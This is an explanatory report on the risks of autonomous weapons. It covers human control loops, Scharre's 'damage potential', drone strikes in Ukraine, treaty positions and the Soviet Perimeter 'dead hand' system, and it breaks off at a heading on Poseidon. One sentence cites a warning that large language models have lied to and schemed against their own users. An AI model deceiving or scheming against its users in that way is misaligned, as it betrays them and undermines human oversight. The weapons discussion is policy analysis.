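# Risks of autonomous weapons: weapons of mass destruction, arms races and shared software faults

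## What autonomous weapons are and how they are used in 2026

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. People set the criteria by which it recognises a target and decide when and where to release it, but they do not choose the particular tank, radar or soldier it will hit. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but have not yet agreed on binding rules.

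The definition depends on what the weapon does, not on its appearance or technology. The Turkish broadcaster A News pointed out in a November 2026 explainer that many military drones fall outside it, because a remote operator may make every targeting decision, and that some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence (AI). A ship's gun that fires on any object approaching above a set speed would qualify. The person who switches on any autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

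### The person and the loop

Specialists describe human control by a person's place in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing.

A weapon with a human in the loop waits for approval before each attack. According to Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, the company's drone software currently works this way. It can find and propose a target, but a person has to confirm it before the drone strikes. The Russian-language news outlet RTVI reported his account in August 2026.

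A weapon with a human on the loop acts by itself, but a person can step in to stop it. For example, US Navy warships have an air and missile defence system with an automatic mode. Once the crew switches this mode on, the system detects incoming missiles and shoots them down while the crew supervises.

When a weapon operates with a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. One such weapon is the Harpy, a loitering munition. Loitering munitions are single-use flying weapons that wait over an area, search for a target and destroy themselves in hitting it. The Harpy's targets are radars.

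A weapon with a human on the loop, the middle category, can be hard to distinguish from one with a human out of the loop. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, illustrates the problem with a self-driving car in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). A steering wheel is some use to an attentive person in a slow car, but in dense traffic at highway speed, with the driver's mind elsewhere, it is "merely the illusion of control". A person who supervises a weapon also needs time to notice that something is wrong, work out what, and act. If the weapon fires faster than that, the supervisor may have no real control over it.

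### What a mistake can do

Scharre's best-known illustration compares weapons that all hunt enemy radars. Suppose they all carry the same faulty seeker, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

The HARM is an American missile that homes in on radar signals. It flies for about four and a half minutes and has a narrow field of view, so to be useful it has to be fired at a known or likely radar. A targeting fault matters only if a wrong object is in front of the seeker during those minutes. A crew that sees the error can stop firing.

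The Harpy flies for more than two and a half hours and searches a wide area. Its operators need only a general idea of where radars might be. It too can destroy only one target, but it has far more time and space to find the wrong one. The operators can decline to launch more Harpies, though they may be unable to recall those already in the air.

Scharre then imagines a reusable drone that carries several missiles and can fly for 8 to 24 hours, perhaps thousands of miles. If the drone must get approval by radio for each target, the fault probably misdirects only one missile, much as with the HARM. If it fires without approval, it can keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

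Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a weapon could do before someone corrects it. It grows with the size of the warhead, the delay before anyone can intervene, the speed of the attacks, the ammunition on board and the distance the weapon can cover. The total for all weapons of one type in use is their "aggregate damage potential". Scharre allows that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. He compares the two by how much harm a failure could do before someone stops it.

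A crew firing a HARM can consider one radar and its surroundings, such as whether it stands in a city, while a Harpy crew can judge only whether it is acceptable to attack radars across an area. Because a Harpy never comes back, launching it is already a decision to use force. A reusable drone, however, could patrol during a crisis before any fighting, and its software might then fire the first shot of a war.

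### Swarms and massed drones

A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust to one another without a person directing each of them. Scharre told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that 10,000 drones each looking for their own targets are very different from 10,000 drones working together. Tens of thousands of drones have flown at the front in Ukraine, but Scharre says people fly most of them remotely and the drones hardly cooperate.

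Cooperating drones could attack from several directions at once, or repair their communications network after losses. Scharre thinks the larger change is in how forces are commanded. No officer can give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers, so armies are divided into squads, platoons and companies, but software does not have that limit. However, a swarm depends on links between its members, which drones that merely fly at the same time do not need.

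### Why armies want autonomy

The most pressing reason for autonomy in Ukraine is jamming. A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. In *Ukraine's drone war ignites European production drive*, Meier told McElroy (2026) that a human operator still chooses the target, but the drone hits it even if jamming cuts the video. A human pilot would have lost the target. La Tercera's *Guerra autónoma* quotes a March 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* in which David Petraeus, a former director of the CIA, and Isaac Flanagan write that no commander can count on continuous human control.

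Jamming also blocks satellite navigation. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that finds its way by comparing what its camera sees with stored photographs of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia built it that way because Ukraine disrupts satellite signals so effectively.

Armies are also short of pilots. The ordinary attack drones that both sides fly in Ukraine need one trained pilot per munition, and *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, The New York Times, 2026) reports that those pilots have become prime targets. On 13 January 2026, in a live-fire test held by Auterion on a military range in Florida, one operator sent three armed drones against three targets at the same time. *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire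 Test* (Inside Unmanned Systems, 2026) links the test to Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme. According to Defense and Munitions, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, while the software navigated, kept the drones apart and guided them to their targets. Both articles on the test rely on Auterion's own description.

Then there is speed. Several missiles coming at a ship from different directions leave no time for a person to approve each shot.

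These reasons favour different kinds of weapon. If pilots are scarce, one person can approve strikes by several drones. If missiles come in too fast for people to react, a crew can supervise an automatic defence and shut it down afterwards. But jamming breaks the link a person would use to approve or stop an attack, so it gives armies their clearest reason to remove human control altogether.

### The record up to late 2026

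The oldest autonomous weapons are automatic air and missile defences, which countries have had since at least the 1980s. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that militaries have seldom used the automatic modes in conflicts. Even with such limited use, the American Patriot system accidentally struck friendly forces a couple of times in 2003.

The most common form of automation in Ukraine is terminal guidance. A pilot picks a target on the screen, and software tracks it during the final stage of the flight, which soldiers call the last mile. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report, states that both sides have so far used machine vision at scale only in this stage. Because a person chooses the target, a drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, though its makers often advertise it as autonomous.

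That difference in wording matters for the largest number cited, about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine by drones running Auterion's software. The number comes from an article by Katrina Manson, which Bloomberg published on 14 August 2026. RTVI's summary attributes it to Meier, who sells the software, so it is a company's count of its own product's successes. The summary also attributes to him the claim that drones have struck targets hundreds of times with the help of automatic recognition.

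A demonstration in the same article helps show what the company means by "autonomous". The Ukrainian translation, InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), describes an operator on a farm in Maryland who launches five quadcopters towards a Cold War British tank, zooms in on the picture from the leading drone, marks five patches of pixels on the tank and presses a button. The drones fly the last 200 metres by themselves and would have followed the tank if it had moved. If most of the 6,000 strikes worked this way, then in those strikes a person chose the target and the drone steered itself only on the final approach, which is called terminal guidance.

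At a winter demonstration in Sweden in 2026, the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors flew a cheap loitering munition with software from a start-up called Scaleout Systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone detected several possible targets, worked out their positions, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. It searched for about 200 seconds and finished the mission in under 320, without needing a communications link.

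People had set the drone's limits beforehand, including the type of vehicle to attack, and a pilot stood by to take over. According to the headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone also relied on a map drawn by a human. The machine therefore selected its target within limits that people had set, with a human on the loop. In a separate test at Karlskoga, the software ran on a small computer that hobbyists can buy. Scaleout reports that the system worked over a range of 5 km in snow at −18 °C with all processing on board. At the time of the Tom's Hardware report, no army had ordered the weapon or used it in combat.

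Two reports from Ukraine describe weapons that killed people with nobody in the loop. They are of very different quality.

The earlier event took place in 2024 and became public in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described it to the magazine New Scientist, whose article is quoted at length in Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026). Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 km towards the front over about ten minutes and then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked whatever it found. Kokhanovskyy called it a one-off test. The drones sent back no video, but remotely piloted drones went to look afterwards and found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, according to Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο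 μέτωπο* reports that Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test himself and that no recording shows the attacks. The claim that the drones killed the soldiers is therefore an inference, passed on by a man whose company supplied the technology. It may well be right, but the evidence for it is thin.

The other event is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer that operators had programmed it to fly to that station and then pick out its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself. They thought so partly because the drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six in which this one flew gave off no radio signals. Investigators also found a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars,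 in the wreckage of drones from the attacks. The one in the drone that killed the three civilians was unencrypted, so the experts could look at its stored terrain images and at code which, they said, listed the kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack.

The claim that software was to select the target rests mainly on the code, which only Ukrainian investigators have described. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody approved the strike in flight, but a drone flying to programmed coordinates does not need an antenna either. The minicomputer could have been used only for navigation. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its products.

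Even by the Ukrainian account, this drone had little freedom. People had chosen the petrol station and the software chose only the spot to hit, so the weapon was closer to Scharre's HARM than to his Harpy. The quadcopters of 2024, if Kokhanovskyy's story is accurate, were much closer to the Harpy. The Molniyas exchanged no radio signals, so they were probably massed drones rather than a swarm.

Zaporizhzhia was also an unusually easy case for investigators because they had wreckage and readable code, and the drone had no radio link. If it had carried an antenna, they would have struggled to tell whether anyone had used it. The same aircraft can wait for a person's approval or go ahead without it, depending on its software settings, and Meier himself accepts that a system could run the whole process with no operator. Ukrainian officials said at a news conference that humans have the final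 call, but Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the country's defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Sellers have reason to overstate how autonomous their weapons are, and governments that promise human control have reason to understate it, so any count of such strikes in 2026 could be too high or too low.

Although the record is uncertain, people who study these weapons worry about three large dangers. Autonomous weapons could be combined with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or become as deadly. States could race to deploy them and cut back on safety to do so sooner. A flaw shared by many weapons could make them all fail at once, before anyone can stop them.

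## Three views: ban them, restrict the worst uses, or field them under military rules

Governments, campaigners and researchers disagree over what to do about autonomous weapons. Some want a treaty that bans certain types and limits the rest. Others want limits mainly on uses that could cause a catastrophe, especially those involving nuclear weapons. The US government and several defence researchers would let armed forces use autonomous weapons under the existing law of war, subject to their own testing and legal review.

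Most governments say they want a treaty. The Bulgarian news site Vesti reports in *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци* (2026) that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of binding rules and only about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) needs consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. In November 2026 its members agreed only to keep discussing a possible accord for two more years, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports.

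### A binding ban

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from new technology, has run one of the most visible campaigns for a ban. Its 2017 and 2021 films feature "slaughterbots", tiny drones that find a person and kill them with a small explosive charge. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned at the end of the first film that time to prevent such weapons was running out.

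Few of these campaigners want to ban every autonomous weapon. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI, sorts the weapons by what they attack. He worries most about weapons that kill people, and less about those that attack crewed vehicles and military installations, because their targets are more likely to be lawful. He knows of nobody who wants to ban the automatic defences on ships. FLI proposes banning weapons that target people and regulating some of the others to varying degrees.

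Supporters of a ban claim that autonomous weapons let a very small number of people carry out mass killings, that they make war more likely, and that nobody can reliably predict what they will do. Each of these factual claims needs its own evidence.

To do twice as much harm with rifles, an army needs twice as many soldiers. Jones (2021), in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, argues on FLI's behalf that autonomous weapons remove this limit, because one person could activate hundreds or thousands of them. Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many people without the support of anything like an army, and he thinks slaughterbots would qualify. He thinks mass production could cut their price to about $100 each. They would need no rare materials, and Jones expects them to reach the black market soon after major powers start making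 them.

Unlike a nuclear bomb, slaughterbots would also be selective. They could pick out people by uniform, ethnic group or face, and they would leave buildings standing. Aguirre accepts that this has benefits, since a fairly responsible government could attack only the leaders of a rogue group and program its weapons never to target children or the wounded. But he thinks selectivity would also make the weapons much more likely to be used. People who might be unwilling to destroy a city could find it easier to kill a group they already hate, and an attacker could then occupy the intact territory. Human rights groups have similar fears about repressive governments. In theory, a government could program a swarm to kill everyone carrying a poster, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

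The claim that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for war does not depend on swarms. Wars are expensive and kill soldiers, and Jones argues that this has sometimes held governments back. Aguirre describes other ways these weapons could lead to violence. An assassin with a programmable drone would be less likely to die or be caught. A government that already strikes targets abroad might do so more readily if it expected to kill fewer bystanders. Weapons that improve as fast as software could also wipe out advantages that major powers spent decades building, which would unsettle the balance between them.

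His greatest worry is an accidental war. Some people defend autonomous weapons on the grounds that machines can die in place of soldiers, and Aguirre answers them with a calculation. Suppose that replacing soldiers with machines in some war saves *N* lives but raises the probability of a nuclear war from *p* to *p′*, and that a nuclear war would kill *M* people. The exchange costs more lives than it saves, on average, if

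(*p′* − *p*) × *M* > *N*.

Aguirre puts *M*, the number of people killed in a nuclear war, at 1 to 7 billion and *N*, the number of soldiers saved, at tens of thousands at most. If autonomous weapons saved 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war killed 1 billion people, raising the probability of nuclear war by 1 in 20,000 would cancel the benefit. He also cites estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades. Raising that chance by a tenth of its value would cause about 500,000 to 150 million expected deaths. The arithmetic is sound, but it counts against autonomous weapons only if they raise the probability of nuclear war, and Aguirre has to argue for that separately.

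His argument for it rests largely on the third claim, that the weapons are unpredictable. A commander needs to know what a weapon will attack and under what conditions. That is already difficult, because a battlefield can easily present situations unlike any in the software's training data. It becomes harder when autonomous weapons fight each other, because an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. Designers then have a reason to replace clear rules with improvisation and to make the weapons react faster. Two such forces might respond to each other in ways neither side foresaw, too quickly for anyone to step in. Aguirre therefore expects the weapons to become less predictable as the AI improves.

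The Red Cross has a more immediate worry about prediction. Soldiers must not attack an enemy who is wounded or surrendering, and those conditions can change within seconds. Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser, told WGCU that machines may fail to interpret the signals a person would use to tell who is still fighting.

Aguirre's further reason is that he sees autonomous weapons as a rehearsal for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In both cases, rivals have reason to race, and he thinks the danger comes from incompetence in early systems and from competence in later ones. He considers autonomous weapons the easiest place for military powers to practise cooperation, because most AI researchers oppose an arms race in them and the public dislikes them.

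#### What the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch would put in a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks for bans on two kinds of autonomous weapon and limits on the others. The draft that states were discussing already included a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supports that ban and asks states to add one on developing or using autonomous weapons that target people.

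It would allow the remaining weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Its example of an excluded target is a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a day. Unlike a tank, which remains a military object, the bus is a lawful target only while it carries the soldiers, and a weapon programmed to hit it might arrive after they have got off.

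Under these rules a Harpy could still hunt military radars, provided its operators could anticipate and limit the effects. A drone that searches for soldiers, as Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters seem to have done in 2024, would be illegal. The ICRC does not regard all autonomy as new or alarming. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under supervision. The ICRC is worried that armed forces are relaxing those conditions.

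In *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025), Human Rights Watch supports a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without "meaningful human control", and require such control over the rest. The phrase is popular with supporters of a treaty, but its effect would depend on how the treaty defined it. If a supervisor with ten seconds to react counts as meaningful control, many more weapons would be legal than if a person has to approve each target.

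The campaigners want negotiations soon because they think weapons become harder to ban once armies depend on them. Before the November 2026 conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty. In a joint appeal that August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line", the autonomous targeting of humans by machines. Their moral objection is a reason for a ban even if the weapons never make a mistake and pose no risk of mass killing or accidental war.

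### Limits on the uses that could cause a catastrophe

Matthijs Maas, Kayla Matteucci and Di Cooke, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, ask which military uses of AI could kill on a global scale. Their threshold is at least one million deaths, across several regions, within a period of minutes to several years. They conclude in their chapter that swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to reach that threshold in the near future, but that the use of AI in and around nuclear forces might.

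Maas and colleagues accept that a swarm might one day cause mass casualties in a city, and that a determined state could expand production. But killing a million people with small drones would take enormous numbers of them, and each would have to carry a lethal charge over a useful distance. It is also unclear whether a state would save money by choosing them over the weapons of mass destruction it already has. They therefore expect armies to see swarms as an addition to nuclear weapons, not a substitute. They leave some cases open, including drones that deliver chemical or biological agents and the use of autonomous weapons for genocide or mass repression inside a country.

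Nuclear weapons already exist, and a war involving only a few dozen warheads could be devastating, so AI could contribute to a catastrophe just by making someone more likely to launch. It could do that without any authority over the launch, for example by giving a false warning to leaders who have minutes to decide. Better tracking of submarines could also make a launch more likely, because a state that thinks an enemy can find its second-strike force (the weapons meant to survive an attack and retaliate) may feel pressure to fire first.

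The chapter ends with a research agenda and does not argue against a wider treaty, but it gives this camp an order of priority. A government that accepted that order would worry more about a faulty early-warning program than about an autonomous drone that attacks tanks, even though only the drone is an autonomous weapon.

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, has made proposals to address similar concerns. Nuclear-armed states have made various pledges to keep people in charge of nuclear use, which Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, considers necessary but insufficient. A president could personally approve a launch and still be relying on a computer's mistaken warning, or choosing from a list of targets drawn up by an algorithm. Kimball expects leaders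 under stress to be prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement.

Kimball wants "firebreaks" in command systems, so that no automated process can lead to nuclear use without human approval. For example, software that detects attacks should have no physical connection to the authority to launch, and states should not let AI choose nuclear targets. He fears that autonomous drones loitering near another country's nuclear forces could make that country doubt its ability to retaliate. He also wants binding rules on autonomous weapons in general, so he belongs partly in the first camp.

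The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, would permit more. According to the summary of NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the risk depends on what the AI is used for. Using it to make communications more reliable or to support decisions carries relatively little risk and would probably make the nuclear balance more stable. Using it to launch a retaliatory strike automatically is so dangerous that states should avoid it. NTI also supports a ban on fully autonomous nuclear-weapon systems, such as a nuclear-armed vehicle that navigates and chooses its target on its own, until people understand the technology better.

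NTI and Kimball disagree most clearly about decision support. NTI considers it fairly safe, while Kimball thinks advice from a computer could weaken human control without anyone formally giving it up. Both could be right about different tools, since the term covers programs that summarise radar data as well as programs that recommend which cities to strike.

Paul Scharre's main concern is that a software fault can appear in every weapon that runs the software, whereas a human soldier who misreads a situation makes one mistake in one place. He therefore judges weapons by the total damage they could do. Nuclear weapons would be an extreme case, since a single failure could be intolerable.

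This way of thinking makes some people wary of permanent bans. In the *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a speaker from the Center for a New American Security, the Washington think tank where Scharre works, argued that it made little sense to ban weapons because of what current technology could not do. The speaker preferred to ask what role people should have in decisions to kill, a question that remains when sensors improve. This argument is strong against the case for a ban based on poor target recognition, but much weaker against Aguirre's, because he expects more capable weapons to be harder to predict.

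### Fielding them under existing law and military review

The US government holds that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for how they use them. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani identify three arguments that American delegates make at every round of the Geneva talks.

The first argument is legal. Armed forces must already distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm for the military gain, and take precautions to spare civilians. In the US view, these duties already require human judgement wherever the law needs it. The second argument is that a fixed standard of control could slow American forces down against an enemy that ignores it, so the amount of human involvement should vary with the weapon and the setting. For example,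 a defence against incoming drones may need less human involvement than a loitering munition over a city.

The last argument is that people can be held accountable when something goes wrong, because lawyers review the weapon before it is used, commanders set the mission and operators monitor the weapon. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that Scharre helped to write, requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, along with realistic testing and legal review. The wording is deliberately flexible. In March 2026 American delegates rejected the term "human control" in the draft text and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

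The United States also makes a humanitarian case. Its 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, argued that autonomy could help armed forces reduce civilian casualties. For instance, a munition that disarms itself is less likely to kill a farmer years later. US officials repeated the general argument in a paper of 4 November 2026, according to Vesti, which cites a Newsweek report. They wrote that nobody has shown that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that obstructing responsible innovation would work against the purposes of the CCW.

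The same paper explains why Washington prefers guidelines to a treaty. States could adopt guidelines sooner and revise them as the technology changes. They would also avoid a legal split between countries that ratify a treaty and countries that do not. The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding document. According to Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026), Russia, India and Turkey support the general US position that existing law is enough.

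Mako and Al-Thani doubt that flexible judgement would hold up in a long war. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli AI system that listed people in Gaza for officers to approve as targets. Some officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name. People approved the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, but an army could have described those 20 seconds as human judgement. The American standard may be reasonable in a brief naval engagement but nearly meaningless when an officer has to review hundreds of names.

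#### The wider process around a weapon

Larry Lewis gives the fullest argument for relying on military procedure in *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), written for CNA, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US Navy. He argues that the common fears either assume technology that does not exist or picture a weapon acting alone, when real weapons operate inside a much larger process. He writes that "there is no such thing as an autonomous soldier or weapon". He concludes that the commonly feared scenarios pose little real risk of civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

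The process has several stages. Long before a battle, engineers test the weapon, lawyers review it and instructors train its users. Commanders then set their aims and the rules for opening fire, and planners choose where to use the weapon and against what. People can compensate for a known software weakness at any of these stages. For example, they might forbid the weapon in cities even if they cannot correct the software.

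Lewis draws on the war in Afghanistan, where General Stanley McChrystal wanted international forces to kill fewer civilians. McChrystal restricted some kinds of attack, and planners placed snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery less. Officers spent more time learning what normal daily life looked like in an area. Civilian casualties fell, and Lewis thinks a key reason was that people had made some decisions earlier and more calmly, leaving soldiers fewer to make in the heat of the moment. The case shows that planning can prevent mistakes by human soldiers, but it is weaker evidence about software, which may fail in ways that planners have never seen.

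Lewis would approve a weapon only for settings in which it can tell lawful targets from protected ones. Software may easily distinguish a hypersonic missile from an airliner and still be unable to tell an insurgent from a villager who carries a gun for self-defence. Such a weapon could be acceptable for air defence but unlawful in the village. His ethical standard is that a machine should pose no more risk to civilians than a human soldier would. A companion report, CNA (2018), likewise recommends that the Geneva talks focus more on preventing mistaken attacks and less on human control as a process. By this standard, a machine that made fewer such mistakes than people would be preferable.

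He also argues that the film *Slaughterbots* does not show a need for a new ban. He says it shows a government killing its own civilians outside a war, so new rules under the law of war would not apply, and that the same attack in a war would already be illegal.

The ICRC's proposal would do more than repeat the existing law against killing civilians, because it would forbid states to develop the weapons as well as use them. A weapon that nobody has developed for war cannot pass from an army to the police or to a terrorist group, and the ICRC gives this kind of spread as one of its reasons. Whether such a ban would keep the weapons from being made is a separate question.

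Lewis does not think the weapons are safe by default. When a drone is out of contact, people have fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding, and there may be no operator available to override it. Standard tests suit software that always behaves the same way, so systems that learn need different tests. People may also trust a machine too much. In one of the Patriot accidents of 2003, the system mistook a US Navy jet for a ballistic missile. The operator had information that it was not a missile but approved the shot, and the pilot died. Lewis recommends better training and assessment, though the case also shows that a human in the loop can fail.

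Part of his reassurance is out of date, because he expected armies to use only narrow AI, which does one specific task, and treated general AI as science fiction for the near future. By April 2026 CNAS (2026) was warning militaries about general-purpose systems such as large language models, which fail in new ways and have lied to and schemed against their own users. His argument about layers of planning and review does not depend on that forecast, but it holds only if people find the relevant faults before they release the weapon.

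#### Talks and practice

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, is more concerned with what happens if diplomats and armies stop learning from each other than with defending any particular weapon. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn observe that the UN talks move slowly and focus on risks and restrictions, while armies are already using AI. Diplomats could end up writing rules for weapons they do not understand, while armies work under improvised policies with little chance to learn from one another's mistakes.

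Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who researches military AI at Georgetown University, think armed forces mainly want to know how to use AI safely and effectively. They want middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain to continue a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, where governments can share good practice and agree on confidence-building measures, steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. They write that this could reduce risk without preventing states from using the technology. But only 35 countries, not including the United States or China, endorsed the summits' 2026 declaration, down from about 60 for each of the previous two.

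A supporter of a treaty could accept nearly all of this and conclude instead that the talks should speed up, because practice is moving faster than they are. Horowitz's argument is stronger against detailed technical rules, which may soon be out of date, than against a simple prohibition such as the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people.

### Russia and Israel

Like the United States, Russia and Israel oppose a binding treaty, but each has its own arguments. Russian delegates have argued over the years that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how people control its weapons. They have also said that autonomous weapons could strike more accurately than human operators and so harm fewer civilians. Russia has been more open than the United States about giving human control a low priority. At a UN debate in May 2023, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many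 delegations put human control first and added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." Hiebert quotes the remark in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

Israeli delegates have likewise argued that existing law covers these weapons and asked other states to keep an open mind about their possible benefits, including greater precision. Israel has a practical interest in the outcome because it builds the Harpy.

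Both governments give reasons close to those of the United States. A government that wants the weapons for military advantage would have cause to give them too, but the reasons could still be right. If autonomy did make attacks more accurate, civilians would benefit whatever the government's motive.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Some of this dispute is moral, and evidence will not settle it. A person who believes that a machine should never choose to kill a human being need not wait for accident statistics. But much of the argument about the three large dangers turns on questions of fact:

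1. **Could states give software control over nuclear launch or delivery?** Kimball and NTI think the danger justifies firm limits now. Maas and colleagues see little sign that states want to automate launch outright, but do not rule it out.
2. **Could conventional autonomous weapons set off a wider war, or a nuclear one?** Aguirre's calculation needs only a tiny increase in the probability. Lewis expects commanders and planners to keep the weapons within bounds, though he accepts that lost communications could lead to escalation.
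3. **Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?** Aguirre thinks some soon could be. Maas and colleagues doubt that swarms will kill a million people in the near future, which is a much higher bar than his.
4. **Is there an arms race, and does it lower safety standards?** Jones argues that a race rewards speed over safety. The American position assumes that testing and legal review will stay rigorous under that pressure.
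5. **How can one flaw disable or misdirect many weapons at once?** Scharre's case for caution depends on how widely weapons share the same faults and how much harm they could do before anyone noticed.
6. **Can testing, varied designs and human supervision contain a shared flaw?** If they can, Lewis's confidence in military procedure is largely justified. If they cannot, adding more layers of review may not help much.
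7. **Can states agree on limits and check that others obey them?** A ban that only cautious countries followed could leave them worse off. Supporters of a treaty have to show that it would restrain the states most eager to build the weapons.

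## Whether software could be given nuclear launch or delivery

Software could interpret data from the sensors that warn of a nuclear attack, advise the leaders who have to respond, send the launch order, or steer the vehicle that carries the warhead. States have automated some of these tasks much further than others.

Computers have processed data from warning satellites and radars since the Cold War, and militaries are starting to use AI alongside the older software. Lora Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), a survey for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems that use AI. Much of its evidence comes from technical journals and industry reports, because China and India publish little about their nuclear command systems.

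AI advice on nuclear decisions is newer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from a Washington think tank and Scale AI, notes that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are entering defence work. No government has announced that such a model advises its leaders on nuclear use.

The closest known approach to a fully automated launch order is Perimeter, a Soviet system that left the last step to people. Every ballistic missile steers itself after launch, but towards coordinates that people chose. Russia's Poseidon torpedo would travel without a crew for much longer than a missile and might have to find its own target.

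### Perimeter

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they ordered any retaliation. Their engineers built Perimeter, nicknamed the "dead hand", which went into service in 1985. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who had worked on it, later described it to Western researchers. It worked roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, the high command switched the system on. In normal times it lay dormant.
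2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as seismic shocks, radiation and sudden changes in air pressure.
3. The system checked its links to the General Staff in Moscow. If they still worked, it assumed that someone who could order a launch was alive, and it went no further.
4. If the sensors had registered explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
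5. If those officers decided to launch, they fired command rockets, which flew across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

Soviet designers considered a version of the dead hand with nobody in the bunker but rejected it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls the dead hand a precedent for automating launch decisions. That description is fair for the middle steps but too strong for the last one, because the officers in the bunker could refuse to launch.

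The value of that refusal is hard to judge. The officers would have known little except that Moscow was silent and that the sensors had registered explosions, and they had no independent way to check either. Their whole job was to act in that situation. They were in the loop by any usual definition, but they depended on the machine for almost everything they knew.

The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in operation. Russia has not explained how the current version works, so outsiders cannot be sure that the officers are still part of it.

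### Poseidon

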